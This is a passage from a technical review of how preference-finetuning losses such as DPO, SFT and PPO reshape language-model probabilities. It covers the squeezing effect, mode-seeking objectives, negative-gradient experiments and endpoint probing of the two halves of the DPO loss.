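Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability on the most likely alternative the "squeezing effect". They prove that, in a softmax classifier where training adjusts only the last layer, a negative gradient lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most likely alternative, whatever the starting distribution.

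If the distribution is uniform, the remaining outputs all gain probability equally. If it has a sharp peak, every output except the peak loses probability, and the loss is steeper when the penalised output was already improbable. The inequality above gives the same pattern. Under a uniform distribution over n outputs, the probabilities of any two outputs sum to 2/n, which exceeds the right-hand side of 1/n. Under a sharply peaked distribution, the right-hand side is close to 1, and the probabilities of any two outputs outside the peak sum to less than that.

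Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a simulated classifier with 50 classes, in which class 11 was the most probable and classes 6, 9 and 10 were fairly likely. When they lowered the probability of class 11, it moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the others barely changed. When they lowered class 42, which started with a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, most of them very improbable.

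They then looked for the effect in language models. They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH (human choices between an assistant's replies) and UltraFeedback (answers from several language models). For 500 training prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of the preferred and rejected outputs and of several others, including paraphrases by ChatGPT, answers to other questions, and random strings of words.

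During DPO on fixed pairs, the likelihood of every tracked output eventually fell, including that of the preferred output. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers fed the model the preferred output one token at a time and added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at each step. This sum rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs, or passes over the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred output by less, from −130 to −90. The next-token distributions had thus become much more concentrated on their peaks, as the softmax arithmetic predicts. The peak tokens need not form a good or even coherent answer, since each was predicted from the preferred text, not from the peak tokens before it.

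These curves record the combined effect of raising one output's probability and lowering another's, which Wang and colleagues note as a limitation. Two further experiments by Ren and Sutherland test squeezing more directly. One varied the amount of SFT before DPO. Longer SFT on the preferred outputs makes the distribution more peaked and eventually makes the rejected outputs less likely, so it should strengthen squeezing. The probabilities of the tracked outputs did fall faster during DPO after longer SFT.

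The other experiment made the rejected outputs more likely before DPO started. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected outputs, then applied the same DPO training as before. The other outputs fell more slowly than under the usual procedure, and the peak-token likelihood dropped at the start of DPO, when the rejected outputs were themselves near the peak. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they also compared answers to 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH:

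| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the modified procedure, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. It was better at every later checkpoint, though the size of the improvement differed between the two judges. The result fits the squeezing account, but the modified procedure also doubled the number of SFT examples, which might have helped for reasons unrelated to squeezing. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar questions.

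DPO's weight w offers limited protection against squeezing because it depends on the margin, not on how improbable the rejected output is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected outputs to which the model already assigns low probability. According to the paper, DPO's weighting is often too weak to suppress the gradients from these outputs, and the fault lies in these unregulated gradients rather than in preference optimisation itself.

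Squeezing improves the model if A is a good answer. But A gains probability because the model already favoured it, not because the preference data selected it. Lowering an improbable output therefore mostly reinforces what the model would have done anyway, whether good or bad.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues describe the difference between finetuning methods in terms of modes, the peaks of a probability distribution. Let q be the ideal distribution that finetuning aims for and p the model's current one. The KL divergence between them has two forms, depending on which distribution supplies the average:

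$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The forward KL divergence becomes large when the model gives little probability to something that is likely under the target, so minimising it pushes the model to cover every mode of the target. The reverse KL divergence becomes large when the model gives much probability to something that is unlikely under the target. A model can keep the reverse divergence fairly small by concentrating on one good mode and giving little probability to the others.

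Suppose B and C are equally good, and the target gives them 0.49 each and gives A and D 0.01 each. A model that puts 0.97 on B and 0.01 on each of the others has a forward divergence of 1.57 nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all four has a forward divergence of 0.60 nats, so it is better by this measure, even though half its outputs are bad. The model that concentrates on B is better by reverse divergence, with 0.62 nats compared with 1.27 for the even spread.

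A model with a free logit for each output can match the target exactly, and both divergences would eventually bring it there. Tajwar and colleagues are interested in what happens on the way, because developers usually stop training early. They derive the change in each output's log-probability after one gradient step, up to a constant shared by all outputs:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_j - p_j) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p_j\left[\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

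Applied to the four outputs with η = 1, the two steps give:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After a forward step | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| After a reverse step | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The forward step raises C's logit more than B's, because C is further below its target. The reverse step raises B's more, because it multiplies each change by the output's current probability. It also lowers A's logit much more than the forward step does. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reverse divergence shifts probability more aggressively than the forward divergence and favours whichever of two equally good outputs already has the higher probability.

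When two outputs are equally likely now but have different target probabilities, a reverse step separates them faster than a forward step only if their current probability is above a certain value between the two targets. For example, if both are at 0.01 and their targets are 0.5 and 0.1, a forward step of size 1 separates their log-probabilities by 0.4, while a reverse step of the same size separates them by only 0.016. A mode-seeking objective can therefore be very slow to raise the probability of a rare output, however good that output is.

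### What the lemmas prove

Tajwar and colleagues connect these divergences to actual finetuning methods in three lemmas. The first concerns on-policy methods. Rewriting the reward in the RLHF objective in terms of the model that maximises it, as in the derivation of DPO, turns the objective into

$$\text{constant} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where π* is that ideal model. Maximising the objective therefore minimises a reverse KL divergence. The lemma also covers supervised methods that keep drawing fresh samples, which have no negative gradient, so by this account a method can be mode-seeking without one.

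Another lemma shows that SFT on a fixed set of outputs, whether filtered or weighted by reward, minimises a forward KL divergence, which makes it mode-covering. The target is the distribution that produced the outputs, reweighted by the same filter or weights.

DPO fits neither description, and the lemma for it and similar methods is weaker. It compares training with and without the negative gradient and has two parts:

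- For any state of the model, there is some choice of preferred and rejected outputs for which the negative gradient makes the margin between their log-likelihoods at least as large as it would otherwise be.
- If the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-likelihoods have an average inner product of zero or less throughout training, the preferred output also ends at least as likely, and the rejected output at most as likely, as without the negative gradient.

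The first part guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but a developer's own dataset may not be suitable. With independent logits, this restriction is unnecessary because the half of the update that lowers y⁻ always increases the margin, adding 1 − p(y⁻) + p(y⁺) at each unit step. For B over D, it adds 1.2, on top of the 0.8 from SFT.

The condition in the second part is restrictive even for independent logits. In that case, the inner product of two outputs' gradients is the sum of squared probabilities minus the probabilities of the two outputs, so the condition is almost the same inequality that decides whether lowering one output raises another. When B is preferred over A, the inner product is −0.415 and the lemma applies. When B is preferred over D, it is +0.135 and the lemma doesn't apply, which is why training on that pair left B at 0.49, while SFT alone took it to 0.53. Tajwar and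 colleagues show that at any given state of the model, some rejected output meets the condition. The lemma therefore supports a negative gradient on well-chosen outputs, but experiments, including theirs, have to show how often real preference pairs meet the condition.

### When outputs share parameters

All of these calculations treat outputs as entries in a table, each with its own logit. SFT on B can only lower the other logits there, and the probability of D falls from 0.050 to 0.048. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, got a different result in a pilot study for their preference method, when they ran SFT on OPT-350M, a small language model, using only the preferred replies from Anthropic's human-preference data. The log-probabilities of the rejected replies rose along with those of the preferred ones, and rejected replies sometimes became more likely than preferred ones.

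Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the probability of rejected outputs to the lack of any penalty for them in the SFT loss. The missing penalty helps explain why the rise went unchecked, but it can't have caused it. The more likely cause is one they also suggest, that SFT moves the model towards the general domain of the data, in this case dialogue. Preferred and rejected replies to the same prompt are both fluent English on the same subject, and parameter changes that make one more likely tend to make the other more likely too.

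Ren and Sutherland saw the same rise, but it did not last. In their SFT runs, the rejected outputs and the paraphrases became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while the preferred outputs kept rising. Randomly shuffled versions of the preferred outputs, which have the same words but no grammar, became less likely from the start. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Training on one output raises the probability of similar ones, while softmax lowers the probability of everything except the trained output. The first effect weakens as the model fits its targets, and eventually the second dominates.

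Their general formula for one update separates the two forces. For an update on a training example u, the change in the log-probabilities at another example o is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

G is the change that the loss specifies for the logits at u, and A converts changes in the logits at o into changes in log-probability. K measures how strongly a change at u affects o through the shared parameters. For example, training an image recognition network to label a picture of a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike. The four-output table has no such spillover between its logits. For a language model, K depends on both the prompts and the outputs. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

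Sharing also complicates the cancellation in the worked pair, where raising B and lowering D left the odds of A against C unchanged. A language model applies softmax separately at each token position. At the first position where the preferred and rejected outputs differ, the preceding text is identical, so the two halves of the update cancel for every candidate token except the two that differ. After that point the preceding texts differ, so the halves act on different distributions and cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when those texts are dissimilar, but leave the interaction between the two halves to future work.

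*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where update strength varies by token and the model trains on new answers at every iteration. It uses a simplified model of the network to identify harmful tokens before each update. Wang and colleagues accept the squeezing account for a single negative update but warn that applying it to whole runs of DPO or PPO "can be misleading". The model changes after every step, and the part of the loss that raises probabilities keeps changing the distribution that the part that lowers them acts on.

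## Experiments that add or remove the negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues compared whole training runs, rather than single updates, with and without a negative gradient. They started with a small artificial problem whose reward they knew exactly, then trained language models to write answers of a certain length, and finally used ordinary preference data.

### A small problem with a known reward

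The artificial problem was a contextual bandit, a task in which a learner sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends only on that context and action. The context was one of 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99, and the action was a sequence of ten such tokens. Each token in the sequence scored higher the closer its number was to a peak, and the reward was the average of the ten scores. The learner was a small language model with 0.9 million parameters.

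The team used two reward functions. One peaked at token 20, near the tokens the reference model favoured, and the other at token 70. Under the formula they used to build the reference model, token 70 is about eight times less likely than token 20, so a sequence of ten 70s is about a billion times less likely than a sequence of ten 20s.

For each training prompt, the reference model wrote ten outputs in advance, and four methods trained on them without drawing new ones:

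| Method | Outputs it raises | Outputs it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The best of the ten | None |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | All ten, with much more weight on high rewards | None |
| Best-of-N with an added term | The best of the ten | The other nine |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | The better output in each pair | The worse output in each pair |

IPO is a relative of DPO that drives the margin between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value, here 10 nats. The third method is ordinary best-of-N training with one extra term in the loss:

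$$L = -\log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \neq \text{best}} \log \pi(y_j \mid x)$$

When λ is zero, the method reduces to plain best-of-N, so comparing the two is close to a direct test of the negative gradient. The added term, with λ usually set to 1, clearly raised the reward under both reward functions and brought best-of-N almost level with IPO. The team chose each experiment's learning rate from ten values, took 100 gradient steps in the offline runs and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

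Tajwar and colleagues did not hold the KL distance from the reference model constant. Methods with a negative gradient moved further from that model, so some of their extra reward may come from the greater distance. However, when the researchers plotted reward against KL distance, IPO had the better trade-off in the setting where the reward peaked at token 70.

The added term also gives the model information about the nine outputs that plain best-of-N ignores. RWR uses all ten outputs without lowering the probability of any, but it is a weak control for this extra information because it also learns almost entirely from the best outputs. At its usual setting, an output one standard deviation above the average reward gets about 22,000 times the weight of an average output.

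The negative gradient helped less when good outputs were common. With the peak at token 20, RWR came closer to IPO. In a simpler version of the problem with single-token outputs, best-of-N beat IPO for this reward function. The team suspect that raising the probability of good outputs is enough when there are so few alternatives.

The added term's loss has no lower bound and often became unstable, so the team lowered an output's probability only while it was above a threshold. The experiment therefore supports a negative gradient that stops once an output's probability is low enough.

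### Training models to write shorter answers

In the next experiments, the reward depended only on the length of a language model's answer. Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the preferred outputs of the same pairs.

| Task | Best length | Is it common under the reference model? | DPO compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | No | Much better |
| Mode Length | 203, the average in the dataset | Yes | About the same |
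| Skew Length | As short as possible | No | Much better |

In Min Length, the preference pairs resemble what the reference model writes, so very short answers are rare in both. In Skew Length, the team cut 95 per cent of the answers to lengths drawn from a distribution that favours short ones. This gave SFT many short answers to imitate, but DPO still did better. A lack of good examples therefore doesn't fully explain SFT's poor result in Min Length.

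The tie in Mode Length is weaker evidence because the reference model's answers were already close to the best length, so no method could improve on them much.

The best possible answer in Min Length and Skew Length is empty, and offline DPO reached an average length of 1.0 in Min Length. These tasks measure how far a loss can move a model, and a high-scoring answer need not be useful.

### Why raising good outputs can stop short

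Suppose the reference model's answers range evenly in length from 0 to 406, and judges always prefer the shorter of two. The preferred answers then average about 135 and the rejected ones about 271. SFT on the preferred answers, run to completion, reproduces their distribution, so the model's answers also average about 135, and any further shortening must come from something other than imitation.

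Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, calculate how far a negative gradient moves this endpoint when training reuses fixed data. Let m₊ be the average of the raised outputs, m₋ the average of the lowered ones, and ρ the total strength of the lowering divided by that of the raising. For ρ below 1, training settles at

$$m^\star = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

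In the example, the average length is 135 with ρ = 0, about 90 with ρ = 0.25, and zero with ρ = 0.5. In Mode Length, the preferred answers are those nearest the average, and the rejected ones are probably too long about as often as too short. The preferred and rejected answers then have nearly the same average length, so the formula predicts almost no movement. This agrees with the tie between DPO and SFT.

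At ρ = 1 the two forces balance, and the model drifts without settling unless the two averages are equal. Above 1, any resting point is unstable. The bandit loss with the added term lowers nine outputs for each one it raises, so ρ is 9 when λ is 1, and instability is expected. DPO weights the two halves of its update equally, so its ratio is 1, but the formula cannot give DPO's endpoint because it assumes fixed weights and w shrinks during training.

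A separate calculation shows why rarity matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO's ideal solution is simply the distribution of the preferred outputs if β = 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model. SFT on the preferred outputs aims for the same distribution. With a smaller β, and π⁺ standing for the distribution of preferred outputs, the ideal solution goes beyond it:

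$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives an answer once in 10,000 draws and that answer is four times as common among the preferred outputs, SFT's target is to give it 4 times in 10,000. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal solution multiplies the answer's odds by 4 to the power of 10, about a million, so the model gives it roughly 99 per cent of the time. Training on limited data stops well before this point, but the calculation shows how different the targets of the two losses can be for the same preferred outputs.

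Moving past the preferred outputs helps only if better outputs lie in that direction, as they do when shorter outputs are always better. Huo and colleagues stress that their formula describes what training converges to, and that only experiments can show whether the result performs better on the task.

### Ordinary preference data

Tajwar and colleagues ran their full-scale tests on two datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better one. On UltraFeedback, the answers came from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For this dataset, they started training from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and scored the results with a gold reward model built on LLaMA 2 13B. On both datasets, DPO improved the average gold reward over the reference model by much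 more than SFT on the preferred outputs did.

The team expected the reference model to rarely produce good answers on these datasets, because human judges tend to prefer longer answers than models usually write. DPO's lead fits that expectation. But the team did not build a version of either dataset in which good answers were common, so only the bandit and length experiments varied how rare good outputs were.

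They also tracked the log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected outputs on held-out pairs. SFT raised both on each dataset, and the margin between them settled near zero. DPO widened the margin, but in different ways:

- With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, both outputs became less likely, the rejected one more so.
- With Mistral on UltraFeedback, the preferred output became more likely and the rejected one less likely.

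Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to separate preferred from rejected outputs, and that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning because they come from models of different ability. In the bandit problem, the likelihood of the preferred outputs rose when there were few training prompts and fell when there were many. With Pythia, DPO achieved its higher reward on AlpacaFarm while making the preferred answers in the data less likely. The improvement must have come from answers outside the pairs, and the loss does not guarantee that those will be good.

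The tuning slightly favoured DPO. The team tried up to 20 settings for DPO (five learning rates and four values of β) and four learning rates for SFT. The highest learning rate tried for DPO was twice the highest for SFT. Both methods used batches of 64, but the team did not compare them at equal KL distance from the reference model, so part of DPO's lead could come from moving further from that model in the same number of steps. A higher learning rate or more steps for SFT might have narrowed the gap, though in the length example above, more training would not take SFT below the average length of its targets.

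### Rare outputs on familiar prompts

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that a negative gradient improves on offline supervised training when the reference model rarely produces the highest-reward outputs. If the reference model already favours good outputs, supervised training may be enough. They cite as support a concurrent study by Sharma and colleagues, in which supervised and contrastive methods performed similarly when the same model supplied both the answers and the preferences. In that setting, the best answers were likely to be already common in the data.

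The condition describes only a tendency, because in the bandit problem the added term helped best-of-N even with the peak at token 20, where good outputs were fairly common.

The study measures reward only on prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Its results show that a negative gradient can help a model reach rare outputs, but not whether the new behaviour carries over to other kinds of prompt. Tajwar and colleagues describe Kirk and colleagues' work on unfamiliar prompts as complementary to theirs. Connecting the two would require training models with and without the negative gradient term, then testing both on a new kind of prompt.

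### Combining the negative gradient with fresh samples

On-policy sampling may explain some of the same gains. Tajwar and colleagues first studied it separately, by changing how many outputs the model wrote before each batch of updates. The more it wrote at once, the staler the outputs became as the updates went on. Fresher outputs gave better results in Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference in Mode Length. On AlpacaFarm, they gave a higher gold reward both for RWR, which has no negative gradient, and for REINFORCE, which does.

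The team then combined the two in on-policy DPO, which trains on newly written answers ranked by a reward model, as does the iterative DPO that Lin and colleagues tested. The table gives results at the end of training, with the spread after the ± sign. A higher reward is better in the bandit problem, and a shorter length is better in the other two.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward, peak at token 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
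|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | No | Yes | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| On-policy RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy IPO or DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Combining fresh samples with the negative gradient did at least as well as either alone on every task. In Min Length, offline DPO reached the same length without fresh samples, so adding them only cut training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. In Mode Length, all the methods again performed about equally.

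Whether on-policy sampling or a negative gradient matters more depends on the task. In the bandit problem, on-policy RWR beat offline IPO, so on-policy sampling alone helped more than a negative gradient alone. In Min Length, offline DPO did much better than on-policy RWR. In Skew Length, the results for these two methods overlap too much to rank them.

According to Tajwar and colleagues, combining sampling with the negative gradient helps because sampling gives the model new outputs to learn from as it improves, and the negative gradient lets it learn more from each batch. They tested the full combination only in the bandit and length tasks, so their results do not show whether the two benefits also add on ordinary preference data.

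### Weakening the rejected term in larger models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, varied the strength of the rejected term in Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. They multiplied the rejected output's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - f\,\hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has f = 1. Smaller values made the preferred outputs more likely than DPO did, but the model ranked slightly fewer held-out pairs correctly. Models trained with smaller values on UltraFeedback could outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and won a direct comparison with it. Yang and colleagues recommend values fairly close to 1 because smaller ones reduce the margin more.

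Their results suggest that DPO's full negative gradient can be stronger than is useful. The experiments varied f but not how common good answers were under the reference model, so they do not confirm the condition about rare outputs. They also do not measure a generalisation gap, although MT-Bench questions differ from the training prompts.

Because f is inside the logistic function, changing it affects the weight on both halves of the update, not just the negative gradient. The table shows the strength of each half with β = 0.1, at the start of training and at a later point where the preferred output has gained 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 15.

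| f | Raising, start | Lowering, start | Raising, later | Lowering, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 |
| 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.0165 | 0.0123 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0223 | 0.0111 |

At the start of training, halving f halves the lowering of the rejected output's probability. At the later point, it reduces that lowering by only 7 per cent and nearly doubles the raising of the preferred output's probability. A better score with f = 0.5 could therefore come from raising the preferred output's probability for longer. Using the same learning rate and number of steps would not remove this difference, and the runs would still end at different distances from the reference model.

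Yang and colleagues also measured the inner product of the gradients of the preferred and rejected outputs. The lemma of Tajwar and colleagues guarantees that the preferred output becomes more likely only if this inner product averages zero or less. For the Llama model before preference training, the average was positive, as was the inner product on 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs. The lemma's condition therefore failed at the start of training on a widely used dataset. Lowering the probability of the rejected output should still have widened the margin between the two outputs on about 82 per cent of the pairs.

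Other methods change the balance in different ways:

- *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) leaves the loss value alone and multiplies the preferred output's gradient by a factor α and the rejected output's by 1/α. This avoids the side effect on w at any given state of the model, but it strengthens one half whenever it weakens the other.
- *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected output its own weight, so that some tokens fall less than others.
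- Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, reweight the two gradients and report better performance than standard DPO.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that many preference losses push in the same two directions and differ only in the weight they give each. A direct test could therefore fix the weight on the preferred output and vary only the weight on the rejected one. Wang and colleagues' split of the DPO loss makes this possible.

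Some of this work starts from the claim that DPO pushes rejected outputs harder than preferred ones, which is true of gradients measured in probabilities but mostly not of those measured in logits. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives an example in which the preferred output has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the gradient with respect to the rejected probability is five times as large. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also derives a gradient proportional to 1/π(y⁻), and argues that the rejected term can dominate training. The imbalance mostly disappears in logits because training adjusts a model's parameters, which affect probabilities through the logits. If each output had its own logit, changing an improbable output's logit would change its probability very little, which would cancel the large factor.

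In reinforcement learning on stored outputs, subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards also changes the strength of the negative gradient. With fresh samples, it would leave the expected update unchanged. Suppose right answers score +1, wrong answers score −1, and half the stored answers are right. With a baseline of zero, right and wrong answers carry equal weight. With a baseline of −0.5, the coefficients become +1.5 and −0.5, so right answers carry three quarters of the total weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calls this share the effective proportion of positives. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) argues for weakening the negative gradient on low-reward outputs in this way, because the current model may learn little from another model's failures.

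Multiplying the negative gradient by a constant weakens it equally for every rejected output, including those the model is still likely to produce. Huo and colleagues propose keeping the gradient at full strength until an output's log-probability falls below a threshold, then reducing it exponentially. This is a smoother version of the cut-off that stabilised best-of-N in the bandit problem. They varied the strength of the negative updates in controlled tests and found that an intermediate shift beyond the preferred outputs could improve reward on held-out cases.

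## How the negative gradient acts on unseen prompts during training

The negative gradient affects prompts outside the training data only through shared parameters. Researchers can calculate this effect at any point in training and track it across checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

### How an update on one prompt changes the answer to another

Lowering a rejected output y⁻ on prompt x moves the parameters by −η∇log π(y⁻|x), where η is the step size. For a small step, the log-likelihood of an answer o to another prompt x′ changes by about

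$$\Delta \log \pi(o \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Lowering the probability of y⁻ also lowers the probability of o if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The same formula, without the minus sign, applies to raising the probability of a preferred output. Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single update breaks this inner product into its parts.

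In an example model with two parameters, increasing the first makes refusals more likely, and increasing the second makes answers shorter. The unseen prompt is a harmless question whose good answer is short and helpful, so the gradient of that answer's log-likelihood is (−1, 1). The table shows how the good answer's likelihood changes when training lowers the likelihood of one of two rejected outputs on other prompts, with a step size of 0.1.

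| Rejected output | Gradient of its log-likelihood | Parameter change | Change in the unseen good answer, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling reply to a harmless question | (−0.5, −2) | (+0.05, +0.20) | +0.15 |
| Brief help with a harmful request | (−2, +0.5) | (+0.20, −0.05) | −0.25 |

Lowering the probability of the rambling reply makes the good answer about 16 per cent more likely, but lowering that of the harmful reply makes the good answer about 22 per cent less likely, because the model becomes more likely to refuse every request. The same update helps on an unfamiliar harmful request, where it raises the log-probability of refusing by 0.2 nats if the gradient for refusing is (1, 0).

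The half of the update that raises the preferred answer can also do damage. If the preferred answer to the harmful request is a refusal with gradient (2, 0.5), raising its probability lowers the log-probability of the good answer to the harmless question by another 0.15 nats. Neither half inherently generalises better, so researchers have to measure the effect in real models.

### Endpoint probing

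Wang and colleagues used these inner products in the 2026 revision of their study to follow the two halves of the DPO loss through training. Their method, endpoint probing, has four steps:

1. Train a model to the end and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Give the final model prompts that were not in its training data and record its answers, choosing the most probable token at every position. These answers are the endpoints.
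3. At each checkpoint, compute two gradients, e for the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints and g for the training loss.
4. Take their inner product, δ = e · g.

δ is positive when a small step on the training loss would make the final model's answers more likely, and negative when it would make them less likely. Since g is the sum of the gradients of the raising and lowering parts, δ is the sum of their two scores. The team computed both scores at the same checkpoints of an ordinary DPO run, using samples of 500 training examples and 500 endpoints.

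The score is a first-order approximation. If Δ is the actual fall in the endpoint loss after one gradient step, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$|\Delta - \eta\,\delta| \le \frac{H \eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

where H limits how quickly the endpoint gradient changes as the parameters move. A score well away from zero therefore has the right sign if the step is small enough, but a score near zero may not. The bound also assumes plain gradient steps. The team trained with AdamW, an optimiser that combines each gradient with past ones and rescales it, so the model's actual steps could point in a somewhat different direction from g.

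### DPO on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The team probed Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B after SFT on UltraChat, a set of chat dialogues. They then trained both models with DPO on UltraFeedback for two epochs with β = 0.1. Held-out UltraFeedback prompts served as familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, the team took only the prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Ren and Sutherland also used, and the finished DPO model supplied the answers.

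On the familiar prompts, the lowering part of the gradient did not clearly move the model towards its final answers. On the unfamiliar ones, the raising part at first moved the model towards its final answers while the lowering part moved it away, but the two later swapped roles. With Qwen, the swap happened between steps 120 and 150. With Pythia, the lowering part moved the model away from its final answers for roughly the first 3,000 steps, and by step 6,000 the raising part did so instead.

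The change is in direction as well as size. Wang and colleagues also computed cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two gradients regardless of length, and found the same reversal. The reversal persisted when they replaced Qwen's most-probable-token answers with random samples at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7.

Raising the probability of preferred outputs appears to help early in training but eventually make the model overfit to those particular texts. Lowering the probability of rejected outputs doesn't specify which text should become more likely instead. Late in training, it moves probability towards answers the model already favours, which is called the squeezing effect.

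Wang and colleagues also sorted Pythia's training pairs into thirds by their DPO weight w. The pairs with the largest weights did not consistently contribute most to reaching the final answers. The researchers conclude that w, which shrinks once the model separates a pair well, works more as a guard against overfitting than as a measure of how strongly judges preferred one output.

### Removing the half with a negative score

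If a negative score meant that part of the loss harmed the model, removing that part should improve it. Wang and colleagues tested this by training with each half of the DPO loss alone. They trained with the raising part from the SFT model up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. They trained with the lowering part from a DPO checkpoint, taken at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen. GPT-5.5 then compared each model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of its SFT version.

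Both removals reduced the win rate, so the early lowering and the late raising were useful even though they worked against the final answers. Wang and colleagues compare their role to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

The team did not scale up the remaining half of the loss, so removing the other half also changed the size of the updates. Some of the early drop in win rate could therefore come from slower training. The late result is easier to explain, because only lowering the probability of rejected outputs can make a model collapse.

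Late in training, the part of the loss that lowers the probability of rejected outputs was pulling the model towards its answers on unfamiliar prompts. Neither run removed that part at this stage, which would have directly tested whether the pull matters. The two runs also show that a negative score is a poor guide to whether part of the loss is useful, so it is risky to treat a positive score as a sign of benefit.

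### The pattern under other training methods

With PPO, by contrast, the raising part moved both models towards their final answers on the HH-RLHF prompts at every checkpoint, and the lowering part moved them away. The two largely cancelled, so the score for the full loss stayed small even though neither half had a small gradient. GRPO's two halves opposed each other in the same way in function calling (where a model writes structured commands for software tools), simulated conversations with retail customers, and mathematics.

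Wang and colleagues interpret the part of PPO and GRPO that lowers the probability of answers as a source of exploration, because making currently likely answers less likely leaves the model freer to try others. They also sorted PPO's tokens by the absolute size of their advantage. The top third had a negative average advantage and pulled the model most strongly away from the final answers, but leaving these tokens out limited exploration and reduced performance.

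PPO trains on fresh samples and ordinary DPO does not, but on-policy sampling alone does not produce the PPO pattern. The team tested this with on-policy DPO on Qwen3-1.7B, drawing new answers to 128 prompts for each of 240 updates. The lowering part again opposed the final answers early and supported them later, with a positive score by step 120, and the raising part's score turned negative at step 150. This was a single run, though, and the team probed every checkpoint with the same 500 pairs drawn from the whole run, so most pairs were not fresh for the checkpoint under test.

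On-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores each token of a student model's answers, is another exception. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. The updates that lowered token probabilities pushed the student towards the final answers throughout training, while those that raised them pushed it away from those answers near the end. This too was a single run, with only 64 prompts in each endpoint set.

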